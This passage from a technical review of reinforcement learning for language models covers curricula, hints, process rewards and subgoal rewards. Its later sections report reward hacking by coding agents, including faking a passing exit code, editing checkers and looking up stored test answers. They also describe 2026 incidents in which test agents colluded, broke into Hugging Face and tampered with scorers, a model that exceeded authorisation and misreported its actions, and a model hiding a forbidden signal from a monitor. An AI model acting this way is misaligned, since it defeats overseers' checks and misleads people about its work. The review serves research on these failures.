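They also trained full-sized language models to multiply two numbers with the same number of digits. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 updates when trained on only three-digit or only four-digit problems. When trained on only five-digit problems, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates. With a mix of every length from three to nine digits, the model learned the lengths in order. With only three-, six- and nine-digit problems, accuracy stayed flat for a long time before the model began to learn the next length, and nine-digit accuracy stayed at zero.

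This comparison is fairly easy to interpret because both mixes have the same hardest problems, and the mix that worked contains fewer of them. A similar comparison with a larger model is harder to interpret because the mixes differed in their hardest problems as well as their gaps. The small-gap mix went up to 10 digits and the large-gap mix up to 18.

Huang and colleagues compare their flat stretches to the one Sun and colleagues found in the factory puzzles. But HAS is a single family of puzzles, and the delay came after a change of reward, so a similar curve doesn't show the same cause. The theory also doesn't explain why the mix of chains in *h1* failed, since its lengths ran from one to five without gaps, which should have helped learning. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, their model varies only the number of steps, while hard problems may also require rarer skills or a search for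 the right approach.

### Hints from a stronger model

When no suitable series of easier problems exists, giving the model part of a solution can make the hard problem itself easier. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, began with Qwen3-1.7B and 2,000 competition mathematics problems. The model failed all 64 attempts at 147 of the problems, or about 7%. During 1,200 updates of ordinary GRPO on the full set, the share of those 147 that the model could solve within eight attempts rose to about 24% and then stopped rising, so the easier problems helped with only some of them.

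Zhu and Han then had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write step-by-step solutions, and they put the first part of each into the prompt. With this help, the original model could solve many more of the problems even before any training.

| Share of the solution shown | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved within eight attempts | 2.2% | 34.0% | 53.6% | 72.3% | 85.4% |

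The training method withdraws the hints gradually. At first, the prompt includes a random number of solution steps, from none to all. If at least half the attempts with a particular number of steps succeed, that number becomes the new maximum for the problem, and later failures never raise it. With a rival method that gives more help after failures, the share of practice without hints stopped growing at about 40%.

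Hinted training on 128 of the previously unsolved problems raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 36.8% to 47.3%, compared with 44.3% for ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems. On a separate set of 22 problems that the original model had also failed to solve in 64 attempts, the average success rate was 31.8% after hinted training and 23.9% after ordinary GRPO. Hinted training therefore also helped with new hard problems, although 22 is a small sample.

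Zhu and Han describe this as a 16-fold gain in data efficiency, but that figure counts only the training problems. Both methods used 1,200 updates, and finding the 147 unsolved problems took 64 attempts at each of the 2,000 problems. The hinted model also received solutions from DeepSeek, a much more capable model, while the model trained with ordinary GRPO received only final answers. Their main comparison does not include a model fine-tuned directly on DeepSeek's solutions, so it does not show whether gradually withdrawing hints works better than simply imitating those solutions.

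### New problems made from hard ones

*MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses stronger models to supply new problems instead of hints. Lu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on about 78,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. About 88% of the problems gave no learning signal, but most of these were too easy. The model failed every attempt at only 6.3%. Some failures occurred because the model reached the maximum response length. On a harder subset, raising that limit from about 16,000 to 64,000 tokens reduced the share of problems with no success from 33.1% to 10.6%.

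Lu and colleagues start from hard problems that a group of teacher models can solve. A teacher breaks each problem into up to three easier subproblems, and may break those down again. The method keeps a breakdown only if seeing the worked subproblems helps a weaker model solve the original. A teacher then writes new variants of the smallest subproblems and combines them into larger problems that require the same kind of reasoning. The training set includes only the new problems that the model in training solves in one to seven of eight attempts.

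Lu and colleagues added one simpler subproblem and its worked solution to the prompt for each of 98 hard problems, after checking that it did not give away the original solution. The model went from no successes to at least one on 78 of the 98, with an average success rate of 46.9%. It apparently had most of the necessary skills but didn't find the right approach by itself.

Training on the new problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average on eight mathematics benchmarks from 61.2% to 69.8%, a gain of 8.6 points. Training on the full set of 78,000 problems added only 1.1 points, and training on the best selection from that set added 5.8. In a more closely matched comparison, the model scored 69.2% after training on the new problems and 63.9% after training on variants that a teacher wrote directly from the hard problems. Breaking the problems into subproblems therefore seems to help beyond giving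 the model access to strong teachers. These scores measure general mathematical ability, so they don't show how many of the original hard problems the trained model could solve.

Hints bring in the most specific outside knowledge, since they reveal part of the solution to the problem the model is training on. The synthetic problems reveal less about any one problem, but they require several strong models to solve, break down, write and check problems. Both methods need a correct solution from the start. Zhu and Han dropped the 11 of 147 problems that DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to solve, and Lu and colleagues discard any problem that none of their teachers can solve. These methods can therefore pass on abilities that stronger models already have, but they can't help a model start on a problem that no available teacher can solve.

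The earlier approaches don't need a stronger model, but they still depend on human knowledge of the task. The factory puzzles need tests that detect partial progress. The graphs need a program that generates easier versions, and the chains in *h1* need short problems with known answers, plus rules for connecting them.

### Learning from failures alone

NAPO, the method in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), adds the least outside knowledge, using no hints, teachers or easier problems. When all attempts at a problem fail, it ranks them by how uncertain the model was near the beginning. For each token, it calculates roughly how many continuations had a substantial probability, then divides the average for the first 20% of the response by the average for the whole response. A ratio above 1 means the model was more uncertain early on than it was on average.

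Failures with a high ratio were more common on problems that the model soon learned to solve. NAPO penalizes these failures more heavily than the others. Zhu and colleagues reason that the model still had plausible alternatives in these attempts, so a penalty is more likely to move it towards a better one. Because the penalties are unequal, a group of failures can still change the policy.

The evidence for the ranking is mixed. Zhu and colleagues compared two continuations of the same training run and called the one with more early uncertainty the good one. Averaged over three repetitions, the model in that continuation learned to solve 120 new training problems but could no longer solve 116 others. In the other continuation, it gained about 118 and lost about 103, a larger net gain.

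NAPO raised pass@256 by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 (about three more problems solved) and by 6.6 points on AIME 2025 (about two more).

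## Rewards for intermediate steps in reasoning and web tasks

A wrong solution to a maths problem often contains several correct steps, so judging each step is another way to learn from failed attempts. A process reward model is a network trained to estimate the probability q that the latest step is correct, given the problem and the solution so far. Developers can use these estimates to choose among finished solutions or as rewards during training, though they have worked more reliably for choosing solutions.

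### Training a model to judge steps

The best-known early example is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. They paid people to label about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to competition problems, and trained a process reward model on the labels. A language model then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the process reward model picked the one it rated most likely to have every step correct. The chosen solutions were right for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% when the scoring model was trained only on final answers.

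Lightman and colleagues did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the scores had no effect on which solutions it produced. Reinforcement learning trains the model to produce more of what scores well, including whatever the scoring model wrongly rewards.

DeepSeek tried process reward models for R1 but abandoned them. It found steps in general reasoning hard to define and their correctness even harder to judge, because automatic labels were poor and human labels didn't scale. The policy also learned to hack the reward model, and retraining that model took extra computation and complicated the process. DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers.

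### Padding and missing steps

Even when the estimated probability q that each step is correct is accurate, adding or averaging the step rewards can reward the wrong thing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the reward for a step as log q, which is never above zero, so every step that isn't certain to be correct lowers the total. Ten steps that are each 95% likely to be correct total −0.51, which is lower than the −0.36 for a single step that is 70% likely to be correct. Using q itself favors longer solutions, since ten of the 95% steps earn 9.5 and twenty earn 19. If q is averaged instead, a solution with one wrong step out of four scores 0.75, and adding 16 trivially true statements raises that to 0.95.

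Trained models have exploited step rewards both by padding their solutions and by making them very short. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the number of steps kept growing when the average step score made up 40% of the reward and a verdict on the whole solution made up 60%. Under a different reward, the solutions shrank to a single step. *Stop Summation* (2025) attributes a similar collapse to the baseline, an average reward subtracted at every step. This penalized solutions with more steps, so the model learned to write one very long step. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that neither padding nor very short solutions improved answer accuracy.

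### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) proposed rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success. This is one of the step rewards that Prakash and Buvanesh tested on graphs. Suppose a policy starts with a 30% chance of solving a problem. Writing down the right equation raises the chance to 60%, repeating the equation leaves it at 60%, an arithmetic slip lowers it to 10%, and a wrong final answer lowers it to zero. The rewards for these four steps are +0.3, 0, −0.5 and −0.1. Because repeating the equation earns no reward, the policy has no incentive to pad its reasoning.

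This is the potential formula with the chance of success V as the potential and no discounting. The intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards for a whole attempt add up to

total progress = R − V(start)

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here the total is −0.3, and it would be −0.3 for every other wrong attempt at the same problem. If GRPO gave each attempt its total as a single reward, a group of failures would still have equal rewards and teach the policy nothing. Progress rewards add information only if the algorithm credits steps separately.

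Setlur and colleagues do credit each step with the change it makes in V, which they measure with a separate prover. If the prover were the policy being trained, these changes would be the policy's ordinary advantages, and adding them would only strengthen the update it already gets from final answers. A different prover can provide new information, but it may also favour steps from which only the prover can reach a correct answer, and the shaping theorem doesn't rule this out. Setlur and colleagues reported that their method needed five to six times fewer samples than training with a model that scores only outcomes, and that it raised accuracy by more than 6%. The method failed completely in the graph-search experiments, which shows that this gain depends on the task and the prover.

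In practice, a network usually estimates V, and a policy can learn to raise the estimate without raising the real chance of success. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained such a network on 10,000 rollouts, then used it to train an agent. The process reward kept rising on validation data, while the success rate peaked and then fell. Training several reward models on different parts of the data did not expose the problem, because all their scores kept rising. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that writes critiques. Its process reward measured how closely its critiques matched human ones. Late in training, the model kept repeating the same critique, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

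### HERO ranks answers within fixed bands

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) presents HERO, which combines a learned score with a correctness check. The score applies to a whole answer, so it does not identify the good steps, but it can rank attempts that get the same result from the check.

A rule-based check first sorts the answers to a problem into right and wrong. A reward model then gives each answer a score s, which HERO rescales separately within the two groups:

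wrong answers: −α + 2α × (s − min) / (max − min)

right answers: 1 − β + 2β × (s − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest scores in the answer's own group. With α and β both at 0.05, wrong answers get between −0.05 and 0.05, and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Take four answers to one problem, with invented scores:

| Answer | Passes the check | Reward model's score | HERO's reward |
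|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but clumsy | Yes | 2 | 0.95 |
| Correct and clear | Yes | 6 | 1.05 |
| Wrong but fluent | No | 8 | 0.05 |
| Wrong and confused | No | −1 | −0.05 |

The fluent wrong answer has the highest raw score of the four, but its reward can't exceed 0.05 even if that score rises to 800. A plain average of the check and the raw score would give the fluent wrong answer 4 and the clumsy correct answer only 1.5.

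This protection depends on how accurate the check is. Tao and colleagues tested several checks on 750 answers to problems whose answers are hard to compare by rule, for instance because of their format. The best rule-based check accepted no wrong answers but missed 32% of the correct ones. With a low threshold, the reward model accepted 92% of the correct answers and 46% of the wrong ones. When the check misses a correct answer, HERO puts it in the lower band, where the reward model can still rank it above the others.

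The bands also give no protection when every answer to a problem is wrong, because the reward model alone then determines the update. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If four wrong answers have evenly spaced scores, the top one gets an advantage of +1.34, more than either correct answer would get in the example above. The benefit is that the model can learn from these groups, which it can't do with a right-or-wrong reward. Ranking only the wrong answers helped more than ranking only the right ones.

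Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after brief fine-tuning on its own correct solutions. Each kind of training used 2,000 problems. The table shows average accuracy in percent on four tests whose answers are easy to check and two whose answers are hard to check. GPT-4o judged the answers on the hard-to-check tests.

| Training problems | Tests | Reward model only | Check only | HERO |
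|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% on the easy tests and 47.1% on the hard ones. HERO did best in every comparison, but its largest gains came from training on easy-to-check problems. Even for the hard tests, training on these problems worked much better than training on hard-to-check ones.

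Some of HERO's 9.2-point gain over the rule-based check on the hard tests may come from more accurate marking rather than finer grading. When a 7-billion-parameter language model replaced the rules but still gave only a yes or no, the hard-test average reached 62.5%, more than half of the way from the check's score to HERO's. With a second, weaker base model trained on easy problems, HERO led the check by only about 2.5 points on both sets of tests.

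The bands seem to matter more than the extra score. Tao and colleagues also tried weighted sums of the check and the reward model, giving the check 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight. On one of the hard tests, these sums reached 60.2% to 61.4%, about the same as the check alone (61.0%), while HERO reached 73.2%. Replacing the reward model with one ten times larger made little difference.

Training on the reward model alone could make accuracy collapse. On problems that are hard to check, the average score the reward model gave rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 updates and passed 40 by update 150. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at update 50 to below 20% at update 100, then to almost zero. On easy-to-check problems, training with the same reward model raised accuracy to about 80% without a collapse. The reward model had been trained on checkable problems, so its scores were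 probably more reliable on them.

### Subgoals for web agents

In web tasks, an agent may need a dozen clicks and searches before it succeeds, and the intermediate steps are often easier to name than those in a proof. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide each task into subgoals, typically four. For example, the subgoals for finding an invoice's total are to open the invoices section, search for the invoice number, open the invoice and read the total. At each step, Gemini also checked which subgoals the agent had completed.

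These subgoals are a useful but imperfect measure of progress. When a successful attempt was compared with a failed one, the successful attempt had completed more subgoals about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. Only 79% of the attempts that completed every subgoal succeeded, and about 40% of successful attempts skipped at least one.

To turn the subgoals into a reward, Wang and colleagues trained a network P to predict progress, using only successful attempts. Progress rises in a straight line between completed subgoals. With three subgoals, of which the agent completes one at step 2 and another at step 4, the label at step 3 is 0.5. During reinforcement learning the reward becomes

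r + α × [P(s′) − P(s)]

where r is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. This looks like potential-based shaping, but Wang and colleagues say that they follow a "pragmatic shaping perspective" and not the conditions of the theorem. The formula omits the discount factor, although training uses one of 0.9, and takes nothing back when an attempt ends. With α = 0.3, an agent that completes three of four subgoals and gives up keeps 0.225 before discounting.

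They nevertheless claim that the subgoals don't bias the agent against the real task, because a separate network estimates the chance of final success. That separation can't guarantee it, since the policy learns from an advantage that includes the subgoal reward. Their own results show the danger of giving this reward too much weight:

| Weight α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
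| Tasks completed | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

Discounting may explain why even a modest weight on subgoal rewards can be too large. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 for completing a task on the 15th step is worth only 0.23 at the start, so rewards for early subgoals can easily match it.

Wang and colleagues tested the full system on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on realistic websites such as a shop, a forum and a code repository. They started from Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters.

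| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Imitation of successful demonstrations | 30.9% |
| Reinforcement learning without subgoal rewards | About 35% |
| Reinforcement learning with subgoal rewards | 43.0% |

Imitation accounted for two-thirds of the paper's main reported gain, from 6.4% to 43.0%. The subgoal rewards added about 8 percentage points, or 13 tasks, though this may be a slight overestimate. Wang and colleagues say they chose α on held-out validation tasks, but every rate in the table of weights corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 165, so they may have used the test tasks.

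The agent also failed in different ways after training. It got stuck partway in about 21% of attempts, compared with 33% after imitation alone, but it stopped with the wrong answer more often, in about 31%. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model that judges success, which often didn't check the answer before accepting an attempt that reached the right page. Better rewards for subgoals can't correct this error in the final reward.

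The method also needs an agent that can already reach the first subgoal at least some of the time, because otherwise the agent gets no useful signal. P can't learn a task's structure without successful attempts at similar tasks. Imitation provided this initial ability here, as it did for VPT in Minecraft.

### A search agent that stopped improving

Verma describes a smaller project, a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching for information. The agent stopped improving when its only reward was for correctness. It improved again after Verma made several changes, including adding a reward based on F1, a score that gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer. If the answer is "Marie Curie" and the agent writes "Curie", F1 is 0.67, whereas an exact-match reward is zero. Verma also changed the variant of GRPO, gave the agent four turns and fixed the description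 of its search tool, so the improvement can't be credited to the denser reward alone.

He then added rewards for the agent's behaviour, making five components in all. When he summed them, the agent learned to exploit the total, and the training reward rose while accuracy fell. He fixed this by making the behavioural rewards depend on correctness, so the agent could no longer make up for wrong answers with good search habits. HERO's bands use the same principle.

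### Fading the extra reward out

Another way to limit such conflicts is to remove the extra reward once it is no longer needed. Sun and colleagues switched abruptly from partial credit on factory puzzles to an all-or-nothing reward. Wang and colleagues suggest gradually withdrawing their subgoal reward, but leave this for future work.

Moonshot AI's 2026 report on Kimi K2.5, a large commercial model, describes intermediate rewards that are gradually phased out during training. Kimi K2.5 can delegate parts of a task to subagents that work at the same time, but in training it tended to do everything itself. Moonshot therefore added a reward for starting subagents. Since the model could earn this by starting subagents for no purpose, Moonshot added a second reward for when subagents finish their assigned work. The weights of both rewards fall to zero, so the final stage rewards only the result.

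Fading out an extra reward restores the original objective, but it doesn't erase what the policy has learned. If the extra reward has led to a harmless but wasteful habit, a right-or-wrong reward doesn't penalise it. If the extra reward has made successful behaviour too rare, the remaining reward may be too sparse to bring it back.

### Where dense learned signals have helped

The gains in HERO and the web experiments came with a reasonably accurate reward for the result and a starting policy that already succeeded sometimes. HERO's bands or a small weight also limited the learned signal's influence. Without those limits, the same kinds of signal lowered success.

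A dense signal can also come from a teacher model instead of a reward model. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) compare ways of using a limited set of checkable problems to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training it directly with GRPO gave 75.9% on MATH. Training an 8-billion-parameter teacher with a sparse reward, then teaching the small model to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, gave 79.3%. When the same teacher skipped its own reinforcement learning, the small model did worse than with direct GRPO, so the dense signal was worth using only after a sparse reward had improved the teacher. In this comparison, checkable problems are the scarce resource. Someone short of computation would also have to count the computation used to train the teacher.

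## Coding agents that earn the reward without doing the task

Subgoal rewards and learned scores can mislead training even when the final reward is sound. Coding agents are language models that write, run and correct programs with little supervision. Their final reward usually depends on whether the program passes a set of tests, and this reward is often flawed itself.

### How passing tests comes apart from working code

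A coding agent can pass tests without writing a working program, using tricks such as printing stored answers or interfering with the testing itself. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a paper on the effects of reward hacking, gives the example of a function that should check whether one list contains another. The agent's version ends the program before any test runs, with the exit code that normally signals success, so a scorer that checks only the exit code records a pass.

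An agent with random parameters would almost never find this trick, because it would first have to write valid code. A pretrained model learned to program from texts that also describe exit codes and testing tools. A stronger prior can therefore make both the intended solution and the exploit more likely, and training reinforces whichever earns the reward. The table gives four cases with invented numbers.

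| Starting policy | Honest solutions | Exploits | Share of rewarded attempts that are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't program | 0% | 0% | No rewarded attempts |
| Knows the testing tools but is weak at the task | 1% | 4% | 80% |
| Strong at both | 60% | 10% | 14% |
| Strong at both, but the task is impossible | 0% | 10% | 100% |

GRPO gives an exploit and an honest solution in the same group the same advantage. In the second row, it reinforces exploits four times as often as honest solutions. The policy in the third row exploits the tests more often than the one in the second, but most of the solutions it learns from are honest. On an impossible task, every reward it gets comes from an exploit.

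### Visible and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the difference between passing tests and meeting a specification. They gave existing coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it could run as often as it liked while improving its program. The visible tests checked features one at a time. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination, as the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The measure is

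gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between visible and hidden scores was about 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three ways of organising repeated attempts. More attempts did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

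The gap also grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. One likely reason is that the long tasks had fewer visible tests relative to their length, about one for every 840 lines of the reference program, compared with about one for every 96 in the short tasks.

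Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, as one would expect from the second and third rows of the table, but this doesn't show that they cheat less. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, yet a program whose features work separately and fail together may just contain a bug, and weaker models write more bugs. Some cases were clearly exploits, such as one agent's 2,900-line "compiler", which recognised the test inputs and looked up the stored answers.

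*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of this ambiguity by altering the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. The instructions might specify a list in ascending order while the test requires descending order. No program can satisfy both, so the benchmark uses the pass rate as the cheating rate. A bug is very unlikely to produce a pass, though an agent might pass because it honestly believes the test is right and the instructions are mistaken.

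### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can also make a model's capability hard to measure. The research organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of the software tasks that the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

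| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the only difference is how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. That ratio is a rough measure of how far earning the score had diverged from doing the task. The 11.3-hour estimate could be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, and the 270-hour estimate counts work it never did, so they don't bound its ability precisely. Excluding the attempts with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

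METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and says the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, which is a reason to doubt the 270-hour figure. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

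### When the habit spreads

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a link between reward hacking, in the kind of training the company uses, and emergent misalignment, which is undesirable behaviour that extends beyond the training tasks. If that link holds generally, a faulty test that lets a model cheat can also lead it to misbehave on other tasks.

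Developers can fix the tests, but they can't find every loophole in advance. They can also use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, or even asking it to do so. One of the prompts in *Shallow Beliefs* tells the model that the training run is partly meant to find weak tests and that reward hacking is helpful in this case. The reward still reinforces the exploit, but the model learns it as something to do when the prompt invites it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the aim as cutting the connection between the flawed part of the reward and behaviour in normal use, where no such prompt appears.

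*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this on arithmetic puzzles in which the model writes an expression into one file and can cheat by editing the file that checks it. Two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were trained with an added instruction that pointed to the loophole. They exploited it in nearly 100% of attempts with the instruction and almost never once it was removed. These rates don't show whether the models became good at the puzzles, and a model that cheats on nearly every training attempt gets little practice at solving them honestly.

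The models also kept the ability to cheat, and a prompt that resembles the training instruction might bring the behaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can leave emergent misalignment that appears only with such triggers, so a test without the trigger would miss it. Changing the model's general beliefs instead of its prompt does not seem to be an easy substitute, since *Shallow Beliefs* reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents generated to instil a belief does not protect a model against emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

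### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Those that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. In its technical report, OpenAI traces related behaviour back to May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company also acknowledges in that report that it failed to act on several warning signs.

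Accounts of the motive differ. OpenAI said at first that the models had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers to the test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. METR relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the transcripts and calls these systems often unreliable, but the evidence that the agents wanted a passing score is still strong.

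The claim that rewards in training gave the agents this aim is an inference, because they were taking a test and METR's investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training. An agent might also pursue a passing score because its instructions told it to pass. According to The Decoder, METR had already called for investigations into how such motives arise from training and deployment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that a model's ability to reason about its own evaluation makes reward hacking more than a collection of separate bugs. The Hugging Face agents had that ability.

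OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, also need careful interpretation. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always describe its actions accurately. It also showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

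Rewarding an agent for finishing tasks, regardless of how it finishes them, could produce this combination. But none of these reports says that it did, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI still planned to look for the root cause. OpenAI also plans to use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, which will require recognising that behaviour reliably.

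The earlier GPT-6 Astra had shown a related problem in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute. It completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off and that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. The institute's figures don't identify a cause in the model's training.

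### MONA and the overseer's approval

Fixing a loophole requires someone to notice it first. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method that can prevent some reward hacking that nobody has noticed. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it, so it can reinforce an early step that makes a later reward easier to get by cheating. MONA passes no later reward back. An overseer, who may be a person or a model, judges how useful each action looks for the rest of the task, and the agent learns from that judgement straight away:

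ordinary training: maximize r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA: maximize r₁ + approval of the first action, and so on separately for each later action

MONA's approval is reward shaping with the opposite aim to the potential-based kind. It has to influence which policy is best, because it is the agent's only reason to plan ahead. A potential-based term couldn't do this. The agent gets no credit for the future, so γ is zero and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) reduces to −Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a given state.

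In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 1, and the code then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because their total reward is 2 rather than 1.6. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests, which is 1 in both cases, so the agent has no reason to make the tests easier.

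The agent given ordinary training wrote simple tests and earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The agent trained with MONA earned a lower reward but wrote better programs. Both agents tried the exploit during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote simulated loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the right decision matched nationality every time, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor did not flag this. With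 MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

This result also matters for monitoring, because if developers penalize whatever a monitor catches, ordinary training can favour versions of the same behaviour that the monitor misses. METR praised OpenAI for not training against GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning, since doing so could teach a model to hide its intentions. In the loan experiment, however, the penalty may not have caused the concealment. When Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, rewarding mentions of nationality, the model still encoded nationality in its tone.

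The third experiment used a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both and earn the reward twice. The fully short-sighted agent pushed in one box, but agents that optimized over more steps learned to block the camera. The approval came from the values of a policy that already behaved as intended, which designers would rarely have for a new task. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the approval, the short-sighted agent could fail the task and needed a longer horizon to succeed.

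The method works only if approval doesn't depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on how well a frozen copy of a model did with the rewritten application, the hidden signals returned. The frozen model responded to the tone, so the tone raised the approval. Step rewards that measure progress by running the rest of the attempt, such as VinePPO's, have the same weakness.

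MONA can't prevent an exploit that takes only one step, such as writing code that stores the expected outputs of the tests. It also leaves the agent with an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. And it removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, so a model that learned to cheat over several steps in earlier training could continue to do so.

MONA limits the agent's capability because the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can see in advance. AlphaGo's most famous move against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to experts at the time, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. The experiments don't show how much capability a modern coding agent would lose, because the overseer's limited judgement was good enough in the two language-model tasks. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems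 of early 2025. They expected developers to be able to detect and fix most reward hacking in those systems, and recommended more monitoring instead. For a project of tens of thousands of lines, someone would also have to divide the work into steps small enough to judge, and then judge all of them.

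## Whether guidance in training makes the result predictable

MONA limits an agent to plans that an overseer can judge in advance. Ordinary reinforcement learning may already impose looser limits of this kind, because a system usually needs a lot of guidance to learn from a rare reward, and that guidance may restrict what it learns. A commenter called porby made this argument on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion that Leong (2024) started with *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?* Leong worried that reinforcement learning strengthens any method that works, including deception.

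### A walker and a distant mountain

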